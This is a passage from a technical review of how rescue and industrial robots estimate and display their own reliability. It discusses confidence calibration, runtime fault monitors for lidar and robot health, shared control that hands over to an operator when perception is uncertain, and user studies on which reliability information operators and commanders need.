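The second is that the operator can use one factor to judge another. If model validity is low, the operator knows to doubt the outcome score. But one way to calculate model validity is to compare the model with records of earlier missions, and a robot entering a building for the first time has no records from that building. The surprise index can partly make up for this once the mission has begun.

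The third reply is to compare predictions with real outcomes, for instance using the Brier score. It is the strongest of the three because its evidence does not come from the robot's model. Israelsen and Ahmed draw an analogy with the Kalman filter, a standard method that combines sensor readings and calculates its own expected error. Engineers can trust that error figure once they have correctly tuned the filter and checked it against simulations and real sensor data. Users could come to trust a robot's confidence in its plans in the same way, but only for the conditions in which somebody has checked it. For a search robot, those checks would have to include missions in smoke.

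### Why confidences should not simply be multiplied

Two components that agree may both be relying on the same mistake. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on robot planning, gives the example of a robot that confuses one object with another. This mistake can affect its understanding of the task, its choice of movement and its updated map at once. Quartey concludes that multiplying separately reported confidences is unjustified unless the calculation accounts for such dependencies.

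Suppose a thermal detector and a lidar detector both report a person in room 12. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and both take the room number from the same odometry. If the odometry gives the wrong room 8% of the time, both reports are wrong in at least 8% of cases. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the operator could be 99% sure that at least one was right. Multiplying the error rates here would therefore understate the risk by a factor of at least eight.

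Multiplying confidences can also make a robot look less reliable than it is. Suppose a report is right only if the position, the detection and the map are all right, and each is right 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9³, or about 73%. If the three always fail together, the report is right 90% of the time. If they never fail together, it is right only 70% of the time. The three confidences alone are not enough to work out where in that range the true figure lies. Reporting the lowest of the three is not cautious, because it gives the best case.

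Engineers can avoid the problem by testing final reports as a whole and counting how many are right. They can also record which components fail together in each condition, since smoke may affect several at once. The separate confidences are still worth showing, because low confidence in each calls for a different response. Quartey suggests that a robot ask the user when it is unsure what an instruction means, and look again when it is unsure whether an action worked.

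## Detecting loss of reliability during the mission

A robot that passed its tests may still meet thicker smoke during a mission than anyone expected. A runtime monitor is software that checks during the mission for signs that the robot's data or behaviour has become unreliable. It can warn the operator, switch to another sensor or hand over control. Some monitors track how the robot moves, while others track its sensor data or the uncertainty of its perception software. Each type can miss faults that another would detect.

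### Robot vitals

Hospital staff combine a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level into one score of how ill the patient is. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) applies this idea to a wheeled robot. The software tracks five "vitals" and converts each into a "probability of suffering" between 0 and 1, where suffering means that the robot is likely to perform badly or break down.

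| Vital | What the software measures | Probability of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How closely the approach to the goal resembles steady driving, from −1 to 1 | 0.06 at 0.3, rising to 0.71 at −0.3 |
| Jerk | Sudden changes in vertical acceleration | Near 0 without jerks, and meant to be near 1 at 0.5 |
| Localisation disagreement | Seconds for which the gap between two position estimates keeps changing | 0.2 per second, up to 1 |
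| Speed | Seconds spent at a standstill or at 1 metre per second or more | 0.02 at the start, 0.68 after 3 seconds |
| Lidar noise | Variance of the noise in a scan | 0.18 at 0.7, 0.88 at 1.4 |

For progress, speed and lidar noise, the software uses an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x is the measured value, a sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value at which the probability reaches 0.5. For speed, a is 1.5 and b is 2.5 seconds.

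Localisation disagreement is simpler. Suppose the robot is stuck on rubble with its wheels spinning. Its position according to wheel odometry moves forward 0.3 metres every second, while an estimate that also uses other sensors stays still. After 3 seconds the two estimates are 0.9 metres apart, and the probability of suffering is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. After 5 seconds the probability reaches 1.

This rule measures how long the gap between the estimates keeps growing, regardless of the size of the error. A gap that grows by a centimetre per second also scores 1 after 5 seconds. If the estimates jump 4 metres apart within one second and the gap then stays constant, the score reaches only 0.2 and returns to zero, although one of the positions is still wrong by 4 metres.

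The software combines the five vitals by averaging their probabilities with equal weights. If localisation disagreement is at 0.6 and the other four are at 0.05, the average p is 0.16. It then sums p × log p over a period to get the robot's health, which is never above zero. Lower values are supposed to mean worse health.

### Problems with a single health score

Ramesh and colleagues chose the curves and thresholds by hand, from preliminary trials and experience with several robots, and they acknowledge that some will need tuning for other robots and settings. The jerk formula should give a probability close to 1 for a jerk of 0.5, but the published constants give about 0.15. This may be a misprint, but engineers who copied the formula would get a vital that hardly reacts.

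Equal weighting can hide a serious fault. If the lidar is useless and scores 1 while the other four vitals score 0, the average is 0.2. A robot that is only on slightly rough ground could have the same average, with all five vitals at 0.2, so the operator can't tell the two cases apart from the health score.

The final step also has a mathematical flaw. The value of p × log p falls until p reaches about 0.37 and then rises. With natural logarithms, it is −0.32 when p is 0.2 and −0.18 when p is 0.8, so a robot with a p of 0.8 gets a better health score than one with a p of 0.2, despite being in far worse condition. An average of five vitals may rarely get that high, which could be why the flaw did not show in the trials. Displaying the average and the worst vital instead would avoid the problem.

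In simulation, Ramesh and colleagues ran the robot 15 times in each condition, with up to 40% rough ground and 7 seconds of artificial lidar noise. Average health fell from −0.7 in good conditions to between −1.2 and −1.5 when they combined noise with rough ground. Runs with lower health tended to take longer (rank correlation −0.93). On a real robot, with four vitals and 14 runs at each of three levels of difficulty, the correlation was −0.77. The robot failed to finish five of those runs, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck or failed.

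This correlation is partly built in, because two of the vitals measure whether the robot is standing still or failing to approach its goal, and either makes it arrive late. The trials also did not establish how often the score would raise a false alarm or how long before a failure it would give a warning. A search robot that stops for 5 seconds to scan a room would score 0.98 on the speed vital even though it is working as it should. No vital checks whether the robot has identified people correctly, so it could navigate a building perfectly and still report every occupied room as empty.

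### Later tests of robot health

In *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover*, Swinton, McGookin and Thomson (2024) used four vitals to monitor the health of a simulated rover. Five seconds into a run, they either shifted the heading measurement by 10 degrees or stopped one wheel motor. Health dropped clearly in both cases. On a winding route, faults combined with planned turns produced much larger drops, and Swinton and colleagues conclude that the method needs to handle planned turns better.

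When the rover's controller compensated for a fault, health returned to its earlier level. This helps in deciding whether the rover can keep driving, but the heading sensor could still be 10 degrees off, and the error in the calculated position would grow with every metre. This health formula also has a flaw like the one in the original. It measures how uncertain the software is about whether there is a fault, so a 90% chance of a fault gives the same health as a 10% chance.

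In tests with people, the health score affected how operators drove more than it improved their results. Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, showed eight people a coloured health bar while they supervised a simulated robot. When the robot was unhealthy, they drove it manually 65% of the time with the bar and 45% without it. They finished no faster with the bar, and their accuracy on a second task fell from 95% to 90%.

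Software can also use a robot's health to choose the control mode. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, compared a system that switches according to expected health with an older one that switches when the robot makes slower progress than an expert would. Operators sometimes overrode a switch within two seconds, a problem that Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, had called "conflict for control". Among the 14 participants with usable data, these conflicts averaged 6.4 per run with the older system and 2.2 with the health-based one. Completion time and average health did not differ significantly, and participants took longer to answer questions in a second task when using the health-based system. The researchers had also programmed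 the system with the hazard in each part of the arena, information a robot would not have in an unfamiliar building.

The most recent work, *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (Ramesh, 2025), extends the idea to several robots. Ramesh reports that cues through more than one sense helped operators decide which robot to assist. The cues improved performance and reduced the risk of failure without adding to the operators' workload.

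### A lidar monitor trained only on healthy data

Smoke can corrupt lidar data while the robot is still driving normally. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, therefore monitor the lidar data directly. Their software normally calculates the robot's position from lidar and inertial sensors, and switches to radar and inertial sensors when the lidar becomes unreliable. It works as follows:

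1. For each scan, the software calculates twelve features. Six describe how many points the scan contains and how densely they fill 3-metre cubes of space, and two describe the brightness of the returns. The other four are the scan's age, the distance between the lidar and radar position estimates, the shift in the centre of the point cloud, and the robot's rate of turn.
2. It rescales each feature using the average and spread in healthy data.
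3. It passes the last 100 scans to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it.
4. It averages the squared differences between the input and the reconstruction. To smooth out brief spikes, it then averages the last 50 of these errors.
5. If the smoothed error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on healthy data, the software switches to radar.
6. It also switches if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

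The autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only healthy data, so it should reconstruct other data poorly. Suppose healthy scans average 20,000 points, with a standard deviation of 2,000. If smoke cuts a scan to 10,000 points, the rescaled value is −5. If the network reconstructs it as −1, the squared error is 16, far more than for a typical healthy value. With this method, engineers don't need to collect examples of every kind of smoke and dust.

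The separate age check is necessary because the network calculates an error only when a new scan arrives. Without this check, the system would keep using the last healthy result if the lidar stopped completely. The lidar in these tests delivered about five scans per second, so 1.5 seconds is about seven missing scans.

The monitor detects unusual data, which does not always mean an error. A large hall might trigger a false alarm if the training data came only from narrow tunnels. In a long, uniform tunnel, the scans can look normal even when the estimated position is wrong. The gap between the lidar and radar estimates might reveal this error, but it is only one of the monitor's twelve features. The software has no equivalent check on the radar it switches to. FIRE-LIVWO, the system tested in coal-mine tunnels, avoids a complete switch by giving poor camera images less weight.

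### The tunnel results

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the monitor on two underground tunnel routes, one P-shaped and one round, each in clear air and in dense artificial smoke. In clear air, the software kept using lidar on both routes. The training data came from the P-shaped route in clear air, so only the round route tested whether the monitor would raise false alarms in a new place.

On the smoky P-shaped route, the software switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data became stale. The lidar estimate later became so inaccurate that its root-mean-square difference from the system's output was about 18 kilometres. On the smoky round route, the lidar stopped delivering updates, and Mukherjee and colleagues say the check on the data's age triggered the switch to radar. But they report the switch at about 35 seconds and the loss of lidar data at about 90, which suggests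 that the autoencoder reacted first.

These runs are good evidence that the monitor can reject a badly wrong lidar estimate. They do not show how accurate the resulting position was, because nobody had measured the robot's true path. Mukherjee and colleagues instead compare the estimates with each other. In smoke, the output differed from the radar estimate by 1.11 metres. But after the switch the output is the radar estimate, so from then on the two would agree even if the radar were 10 metres out.

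The whole 1.11-metre difference must therefore come from the first 28% of the run, before the switch. For the full run to average 1.11 metres, the lidar and radar estimates must have been about 2.1 metres apart during that time, compared with only 6.5 centimetres in clear air. The lidar may already have been drifting well before the alarm, but there were no true positions to check against, so the radar could equally have been at fault.

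The researchers also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered. Without the six features for the number and density of points, the switch came at 125 seconds, only 5 seconds before the data became stale, so these features provided most of the early warning. Other versions switched between 74 and 80 seconds, but these small differences may mean little. Disabling the age check can only delay an alarm, yet the switch came 1.3 seconds earlier without it, so the timing must vary for other reasons.

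The earliest switch also gave the closest agreement with radar, but this is not evidence that it was the best time to switch, because a system that used radar from the start would have agreed perfectly. To judge the timing, testers would need to know when the error in the lidar position first exceeded the allowed limit.

### Handing control to the operator

When no other sensor can take over, a person may have to. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built such a system for a robot arm that hangs from a crane and works on industrial pipes and valves. The operator moves a second arm, which transmits forces back to the hand, and wears a headset that shows camera images and a 3D model of the site. Perception software locates the target and pushes the robot's arm towards it. The system combines the two inputs:

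command = α × operator's input + (1 − α) × software's input

α = 1 if u > β, and ½ otherwise

Here u is the uncertainty of the perception software, and β is the threshold. Suppose the operator pushes left with 10 newtons while the software, because of a bad scan, pushes right with 10. With α at ½, the two cancel and the arm receives no net push. If u rises above β, the software's input is removed and the arm receives the operator's full 10 newtons.

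Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the system to grasp a valve they could not see directly. Lee and colleagues first compared three ways of controlling the arm, then made the perception software fail.

| Control | People who succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, with a video screen | 13 of 15 | 160 seconds |
| Manual, with force feedback and headset | 14 of 15 | 149 seconds |
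| SPIRIT, perception working | 15 of 15 | 62 seconds |
| Guidance always on, perception failing | 6 of 15 | 335 seconds |
| SPIRIT, perception failing | 15 of 15 | 78 seconds |

The difference between 6 and 15 successes is too large to attribute to chance, but the two groups of runs involved different failures. In the SPIRIT runs, the researchers added random noise to the 3D scan. The same noise could have broken the robot in the runs with guidance always on, so there they shook the guidance back and forth by up to 10 centimetres, ten times per second. Lee and colleagues suspect that a real failure would be worse, since a sudden jump in the estimated position could cause a collision. A small, steady error might be harder to notice than either the shaking or a jump. The researchers had also used the same kind of scan noise to choose their method for estimating uncertainty, so the study shows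 that SPIRIT handles a failure its designers had prepared for.

They set β at the upper end of the uncertainty recorded under normal conditions. This requires no examples of failure, but it leaves the miss rate unknown. If the software gives the wrong valve position with low uncertainty, u stays below β and the guidance remains on. A single unusually high reading in the normal data could also raise β and delay later alarms.

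The uncertainty u is a single score that sums six variances, three for position and three for rotation. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres in position adds as much to u as one of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in rotation. Uncertainty in rotation may not matter when the robot grasps a round object, but it could determine whether a grasp on a valve handle succeeds.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRIT also depends on the operator being able to do the job by hand. In smoke, the operator's camera images may fail at the same time as the perception software. The researchers have not yet tested the system on failures that occur naturally outdoors.

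### Late warnings and false alarms

A monitor that reacts to every unusual reading gives early warnings but many false alarms. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several unusual readings in a row, but this delays detection. Suppose a monitor checks the data once per second, healthy data exceed the threshold in 1% of checks, faulty data exceed it in 50%, and each check is independent. If one unusual reading triggers the alarm, the monitor detects a fault in about 2 seconds on average but gives a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If it requires three in a row, detection takes about 14 seconds on average, and false alarms occur about every 12 days.

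| Readings in a row needed for an alarm | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | About 0.4 | 6 seconds |
| 3 | About 0.004 | 14 seconds |

False alarms are harder to remove in practice because readings are rarely independent. An unfamiliar doorway that causes one unusual reading will probably cause several.

Averaging also delays the alarm, especially for faults that only just exceed the threshold. The lidar monitor averages 50 errors, which span 10 seconds. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the healthy error is 0.5. If smoke immediately raises the error to 2, the average crosses the threshold after 17 scans, or 3.4 seconds. If the error rises only to 1.1, this takes 42 scans, or 8.4 seconds, during which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers more than 4 metres. The real delay could be longer, because each error is calculated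 from 100 scans, which still include up to 20 seconds of healthy data when the smoke begins.

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile means that 1% of the unsmoothed errors in the training data were above it, not that 1% of the monitor's alarms will be false. At five scans per second, that would be 180 such errors per hour. Smoothing removes many of them, but only long runs in healthy conditions can show how many alarms remain.

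Swinton and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by letting the threshold vary with the rover's health and behaviour. This allows for brief disturbances, but a threshold that rises with the error can hide a lasting fault. They did not count false alarms over repeated runs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. After a false alarm in SPIRIT, the operator loses the software's guidance, and the valve task took about 90 seconds longer without it. After a missed alarm, the arm could hit a pipe, so a low threshold makes sense. False alarms do much more harm if they stop a search and leave people waiting for rescue. To prevent rapid switching between modes, engineers can also require the error to stay below a second, lower threshold for some time before the system returns to its normal mode.

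### Telling the operator about a switch

If the lidar and radar positions are 2 metres apart when the system switches, the robot will suddenly jump 2 metres on the operator's map. An operator who doesn't know why may think that the robot has moved, or may go on trusting rooms that it labelled before the jump. For the invented search robot, a useful message might read:

> 14:32:10: Position now comes from radar because lidar data are abnormal. Positions since 14:31:40 may be wrong. Check rooms 12 and 13 again before using their results.

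The message gives a time before the alarm because the fault probably began earlier. Engineers can estimate how much earlier from the monitor's delay in tests. The message also does not imply that the problem is solved, since radar has errors of its own.

Operators need to know immediately when control passes to them. SPIRIT displays the current share of control and the perception software's uncertainty, gives audible cues, and lets the operator override a change of control with a foot pedal. On a scale from 1 to 8, participants rated their awareness of how much control they had at 6.1 on average, but their ability to anticipate the robot's actions at only 5.2.

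A warning should also make clear what the operator should do next. One participant in the health-bar study found green and red helpful for choosing a control mode but did not know how to respond to amber. Participants also suggested sounds or a blinking bar to draw attention to low health. The system should announce the return to normal operation, because an operator who missed it could keep steering against the software.

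## Finding out what users need to see

During a search, a robot can produce a confidence estimate for every room, several health scores and a string of warnings. An operator who is also talking to a crew by radio cannot read them all. Designers can choose which to show by first identifying the decisions users make, then the facts that would change each one.

### From decisions to information

For the invented room-search robot, the work could go as follows:

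1. List the decisions. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, gives three for the operator: whether the robot can cross the ground ahead, where it should go and what it should do next. The incident commander's decisions change as the incident develops. According to Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024), in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, commanders of volunteer brigades first choose people and equipment, and on site the team decides whether and how to enter the building.
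2. Ask what would change each decision. A "no person" report is a reason to keep the crew out in clear air but not in smoke, so the commander needs to know the visibility. The robot's battery temperature would not change the decision.
3. Work out how precise and how fresh each fact must be. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per minute that somebody enters an empty room. In clear air, the chance that a "no person" room is occupied then rises from 0.6% at the scan to the 2% threshold for searching in about 14 minutes, so the commander needs the time of the scan to the nearest minute. The operator needs the age of the robot's position in seconds.
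4. Watch users work under realistic pressure, and correct the list.

Experienced people often cannot say what information they use, because much of their skill has become habit. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) suggests asking about a recent case instead. The user describes it step by step while the interviewer builds a timeline. They go through the timeline again, and the interviewer asks what information the user needed at each point, where it came from and how the user knew whether to trust any guidance. Other questions ask about times when the user's own judgement differed from what the equipment indicated. An operator who once ignored a thermal detection can explain what looked wrong about it, and the display should probably show that clue.

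Written procedures tend to leave out such clues. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors she could see on the buildings downtown. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no take-offs until after lunch.

Hoffman also advises interviewing "clients", the people who use what the expert produces, such as pilots who use weather forecasts. A robot operator's clients include the incident commander. Even if a display suits the operator perfectly, the commander might hear only "no person in room 12" over the radio and not know how smoky the room was.

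### What interviews, questionnaires and exercises miss

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons and rare cases, but people have trouble imagining equipment they have never used. Li and colleagues point out that in most earlier studies of firefighting drones, firefighters knew the drones only from descriptions, pictures or videos. They therefore flew two drones in two firefighting exercises and interviewed people afterwards. Firefighters found the drones' visual signals adequate, but the spoken instructions and the interface caused information overload. Commanders and firefighters thought that information could go to the whole team, not just to the commander. To avoid adding to the overload, the system would have to send different information to different people.

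A questionnaire can reach people in many places, but its answers are hard to turn into requirements. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 firefighters, medics and other emergency staff in eight countries. Twenty of them said how accurate a robot's interpretation of a scene, such as the identity of an object, would need to be. On average, they wanted 74.6% accuracy to trust it and 67.8% to find it useful.

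A single accuracy percentage is of little use as a requirement, since misses and false alarms need separate limits. One respondent said, more helpfully, that any accuracy is acceptable as long as responders know how reliable the information is.

Pressure can also change what information people are able to use. In *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring* (Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues, 2026), 63 incident commanders led operations in virtual reality. Some used a standard board for tracking a crew's air supply, while others used an automated board that also showed each crew member's physical strain. The automated board reduced commanders' reported mental load when the crew rescued a missing person without trouble, but increased it when a crew member had an accident and radio contact broke off.

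A questionnaire about what commanders want to see would probably have missed that reversal. But the commanders were using the new board for the first time, and the analysis covers only how demanding they found the task, not how good their decisions were.

### What 13 expert operators wanted

*Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 people who regularly operate remote machinery with a robot arm. Four worked in nuclear maintenance and decommissioning, three underwater and three in bomb disposal, and three were surgeons. In interviews averaging 47 minutes, the researchers asked whether the operators felt confident that the machine would do as intended, and why. They also asked how operators coped with delays, which actions were urgent and when they would let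 the machine take the lead.

The researchers then sorted the operators' remarks into requirements. They gave 3 points for a "must have", 2 for a "should have", 1 for a "could have" and −3 for a "will not have", then divided each total by 13.

| Requirement | Score | Operators for whom it was a "must have" |
|---|---|---|
| An engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do | 2.54 | 11 |
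| Testing and training in simulation, then on a mock-up, then on site | 1.85 | 4 |
| Several camera views, both fixed and movable | 1.77 | 7 |
| Health warnings that explain the cause and effect of a fault | 1.77 | 4 |
| Many hours of practice with a system that rarely goes wrong | 1.54 | 6 |

The lower-ranked items were safety systems that stop the machine in a safe state, a fixed overview of the scene, clear communication with a support team, and sharp, smooth video.

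Operators valued engineering knowledge because it let them predict the machine's behaviour and explain surprises, which helped them keep or regain their trust. They wanted health warnings for much the same reason. A warning that a motor is overheating is more useful if it adds that the operator is gripping too hard. Louca and colleagues gave the operators a list of example features to discuss. Health warnings were not on the list, but 10 of the 13 operators raised them, which makes this one of the study's more convincing findings.

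The surgeons also wanted to know their system's limits, but they cared less about how it worked. They relied on the supplier's reputation, accredited safety checks and engineers who could step in when something failed. That is reasonable when an expert is available, but the operator of a robot in a burning building may not be able to reach one.

An average score can hide disagreement. Force feedback in systems with a delay had an average score of zero because five operators wanted it to some degree and three rejected it. A designer who read only the average might conclude that the operators were indifferent.

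Louca and colleagues conclude that training should come before new technical features. They base this on the preferences of a few experienced operators, and they did not test whether meeting the requirements leads to better decisions. These operators also controlled their machines directly, and most could learn how an arm works, joint by joint. Nobody can understand a person-detecting neural network that way. The nearest substitute is probably a record of how often the network is wrong under different conditions, and practice on cases with known answers.

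### What the EASIER project adds

The Austrian project EASIER set out to study emergency services' trust in robots. According to FFG, Austria's research funding agency, these services would not yet accept fully autonomous robots, so the project chose robots whose level of autonomy can change. Its concept paper, *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response* (2022), describes a plan to study how shared autonomy, interaction design and transparency relate to the operator's trust and mental load. The project also aimed to develop non-invasive ways to measure both continuously.

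The first results came mainly from students. EASIER reports a navigation study from November 2022 with 39 participants, most of them studying psychology or software engineering. A year later, in a study of explanations and interface types, around 40 people used a simulated robot in an indoor disaster scenario.

*Impact of Robot Related User Pre-experience on Cognitive Load* (Frering, Koenczoel and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the first study, people with more experience of robots, video games and gamepads felt less mental load when they controlled a real robot through a virtual-reality headset. But they rated the system as less trustworthy and less satisfying, perhaps because they expected more of it. Designers who test an interface only on beginners may therefore overestimate how much professionals will trust and like it. Whether the experienced users' lower trust ratings were more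 accurate depends on how reliable the robot was.

### Success rates and failure cases

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people interpret a robot's record. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or kept failing checks on whether they had read the information. Of the remaining 101 participants, 74 had little or no experience with robots.

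Each participant judged 16 kitchen tasks that robot arms had attempted in published research. Each task came with a picture and a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four. Participants rated how they felt about the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success matching the robot's real success rate.

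| Information | Example | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | The robot expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Past success rate on a similar task | It succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Estimated failure case | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Past failure case on a similar task | It grasped the can, then stopped | 71% |

All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, both before and after the video, and success rates had a larger effect than failure cases. But the amount of information explained only about 1% of the variation in whether people would be comfortable with the robot in their home or trust it to work alone. High success rates made people more comfortable, but failure cases did not. Failure cases are still worth including because, although learning that a robot may drop a pan lid shouldn't reassure anyone, it tells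 people what to watch for.

Participants who felt informed did not always predict correctly. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. The 16 tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right slightly more often. Someone who predicted success only for tasks with a success rate above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. These comparisons are slightly unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure.

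Participants were most likely to call a robot's past success rate on a similar task useful, but it did not significantly improve their predictions. This may be because success rates can differ widely even between similar tasks. One robot in the study put a can of soup in the refrigerator in 4 of 5 attempts but put a bottle of tea in the door in only 1 of 5. Across all 16 tasks, the rates for the requested and similar tasks differed by an average of 30 percentage points, though some of that gap is chance because most of the rates come from only five attempts. A commander who relies on a robot's test results from light smoke could be just as wrong about its reports from thick smoke.

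Sheidlower and colleagues took real results for the requested task and labelled them as the robot's estimates, so participants never saw a badly calibrated one. A working robot's estimates could be much worse.

The researchers also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm try to put soup cans on a shelf, which it regularly failed to do. Most found all four kinds of information useful, but the group was too small to reveal any differences between the kinds unless they were large. Seeing the robot in person seemed to make people more concerned about damage, and one asked whether a failure would harm "anything or anyone".

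Much of this may not carry over to hazardous work. The participants were mostly novices judging household chores, with time to think and nothing at stake. Feng and colleagues note that novice operators tend to rely more on explicit feedback than experienced ones and to choose more cautiously. The participants could also see whether the robot had succeeded, which operators in hazardous places often cannot do. The acceptable success rates are especially unlikely to transfer. One participant distrusted any success rate below 70%, but a commander may have to act on a 3% chance that somebody is in a room.

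### Matching information to decisions

Operators, commanders and analysts need different information partly because they have different amounts of time. The operators in Louca and colleagues' study had to react to some events within 3 seconds. The analysts who found the hole under Fukushima's Unit 3 reactor announced it five months after the drone flights, and they could study raw footage that would overwhelm an operator.

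The information responders want also depends on their rank. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, junior responders mostly wanted locations, distances and risks, while senior responders wanted risks and wider context, such as the nearest medical centre.

In the table below, "evidence" means that relevant users described the need or that a real case revealed it. It does not show that displaying the information improves decisions, which would take an experiment to test. None of these studies interviewed analysts, so the entries for analysts are based on TEPCO's dose-rate errors at Fukushima.

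| User | Decision | Information needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keep relying on the robot's position, or take over? | Where the position comes from, and the cause of any fault | Evidence for the fault: ten of 13 expert operators raised health warnings. Inference for the source |
| Operator | Is the robot still where the map shows it? | Age of the position, in seconds | Evidence: operators must react to some events within 3 seconds |
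| Operator | Scan the room again? | How the robot tends to fail in these conditions, such as missing a body behind hot smoke | Inference from novices judging household tasks |
| Commander | Keep the crew out of a "no person" room? | How often such reports are wrong at this visibility | Inference from the costs of a miss and a needless entry |
| Commander | Rely on an earlier scan? | Time of the scan, to the minute, and what has changed since | Evidence that conditions change fast, from responders. Inference for the precision |
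| Commander | Send a crew now, or check first? | What a second scan or another sensor could settle, and how long it would take | Inference |
| Analyst | Use a dose rate to plan work or design equipment? | Raw data, settings, calibration source and what the error range leaves out | Evidence: a wrong threshold and calibration curve made a published figure eight times too high |
| Analyst | Accept a surprising reading? | Independent measurements, and each sensor's separate reading | Evidence: one dosimeter out of four read too high |

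## Designing the display of reliability

Designers who know which facts would change a user's decision must still choose how many to show, when, and in what form. Adding information does not always help. In several experiments people made little use of the extra detail, and in one they tended to follow a robot's confidence reports even when software had picked the reports at random.

### What to show: state, reasons and projection

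Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a widely used starting point. Situation awareness means perceiving your surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* that the model sorts the information on a robot's display into three levels that match these abilities. The examples apply the model to the invented room-search robot.

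| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot's current state, goals and plan | Scanning room 12, then room 13 |
| 2 | The reasons for its choices, including what the surroundings allow | Using the east door because rubble blocks the west one |
| 3 | What the robot expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Should finish this floor in 10 minutes, or 15 if the smoke thickens |

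Boyce and colleagues tested the model on 45 students, who watched a simulated ground vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers. Each student saw one of three displays. The simplest used an icon to show the state of the vehicle's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red. The second added map zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain could harm or help the vehicle. The third also changed the opacity of some zones to mark them as uncertain, and added an icon for the vehicle's expected state at the end of the route.

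| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons, projection and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Trust score before and after | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 66 | 78 | 70 |
| Students out of 15 who named the current status icon as useful | 14 | 5 | 12 |

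Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no comparison between two individual groups was. The differences in usability could be due to chance. The clearest result was that none of the 15 students with the fullest display named the uncertainty markings or the projected status when asked which parts they had used or found useful. Twelve named the plain status icon.

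Boyce and colleagues regard the experiment as a pilot because the groups were small. The task also gave students little reason to care about uncertainty, because they made no decisions for the vehicle and none of the eight questions they answered during the runs was about how certain a zone was. People may well ignore uncertainty when nothing depends on it, but a commander's decision about whether to search a room could depend on it.

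In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill analyzed data from 140 online participants who each completed three missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings per mission. The robot scanned each building first and called it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

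Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or with a list of what each sensor had detected.

| | Verdict alone | With confidence | With sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot: correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
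| Faulty robot: successful missions | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Faulty robot: trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Perfect robot: correct decisions | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Perfect robot: trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

Both kinds of explanation greatly improved decisions with the faulty robot, but neither made a significant difference with the perfect robot. The slightly lower score with confidence statements may be due to chance, or the perfect robot may have expressed doubt when it was right and people sometimes acted on that doubt.

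The confidence statements helped because the robot's confidence sometimes fell when its camera missed a gunman. The microphone and chemical sensor still worked, and confidence fell when the sensors' readings conflicted. If smoke had impaired all the sensors in the same way, their readings might not have conflicted and the robot's confidence might not have fallen.

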